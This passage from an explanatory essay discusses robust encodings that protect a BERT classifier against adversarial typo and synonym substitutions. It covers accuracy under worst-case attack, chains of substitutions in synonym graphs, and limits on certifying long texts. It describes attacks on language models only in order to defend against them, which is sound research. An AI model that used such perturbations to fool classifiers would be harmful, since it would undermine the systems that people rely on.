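In a second experiment, the relation between words is transitive. The attacker may rearrange all the inner letters of a word, so "trial" can become "trail". If one word is a rearrangement of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is also a rearrangement of the third, so each component contains only words with the same first letter, last letter and inner letters.

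Giving each component one code then reduces accuracy much less. Average accuracy was 81.4% both on unaltered text and in the worst case, 4.8 points below the 86.2% that BERT alone reached on unaltered text. For ordinary typing errors, the loss with one code per component was 13.5 points. Chains probably explain much of the difference, since they can connect words that no single misspelling could confuse.

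### From typing errors to synonyms

Jones and colleagues write that their framework "extends easily" to replacements with synonyms, but they tested only changes in spelling. One can follow the same procedure with synonyms by drawing a graph of the allowed replacements, choosing clusters that balance stability and fidelity, and running the classifier on every possible encoding, but the results may not be as good.

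Spelling chains can't drift as far as synonym chains because every link preserves the same property. Each allowed typing error keeps a word's first and last letters, so all the words in a component share those letters, like "at", "aunt", "abet", "abrupt" and "about". "Good" and "bad" can never share a component because they begin with different letters. A synonym link preserves part of a word's meaning, but that part can change from one link to the next. The link from "good" to "sound" preserves the idea of health, and the link from "sound" to "heavy" preserves the depth of sleep.

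A designer could impose such a property by allowing links only between words that a sentiment list puts in the same group (favourable, unfavourable or neutral). If the list was correct, no chain could then lead from a favourable word to an unfavourable one. However, the guarantee would cover fewer substitutions. For example, it would no longer cover replacing "sound" with "heavy", even in a sentence about sleep, where the two are synonyms.

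The measure of fidelity would also need to change. It depends only on how often words occur, so merging "good" with "bad" counts as the same loss as merging "good" with an equally frequent word of praise. Jones and colleagues mention that word vectors could replace the meaningless vectors they use, but ordinary word vectors put opposites close together. The right measure also depends on the task. In their example, the numbers 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to tell odd numbers from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after division by three. Similarly, "good" and "bad" could share a code in a program that sorts news by topic, but not in one that classifies film reviews.

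Requiring denser links within a cluster, as the Turkish database does, would limit drift without a sentiment list. But any rule that splits a component gives at least one pair of neighbours different codes, so the classifier still has to be robust to replacing one with the other.

This is harder to check for long texts. Jones and colleagues assumed that an attack succeeded whenever a text had more than 10,000 possible encodings, which happened for only 0.009% of their test examples. A text with 14 words that can each have two codes has 16,384 possible encodings. Many film reviews could exceed the limit, and certifying them would require a method such as interval bound propagation.
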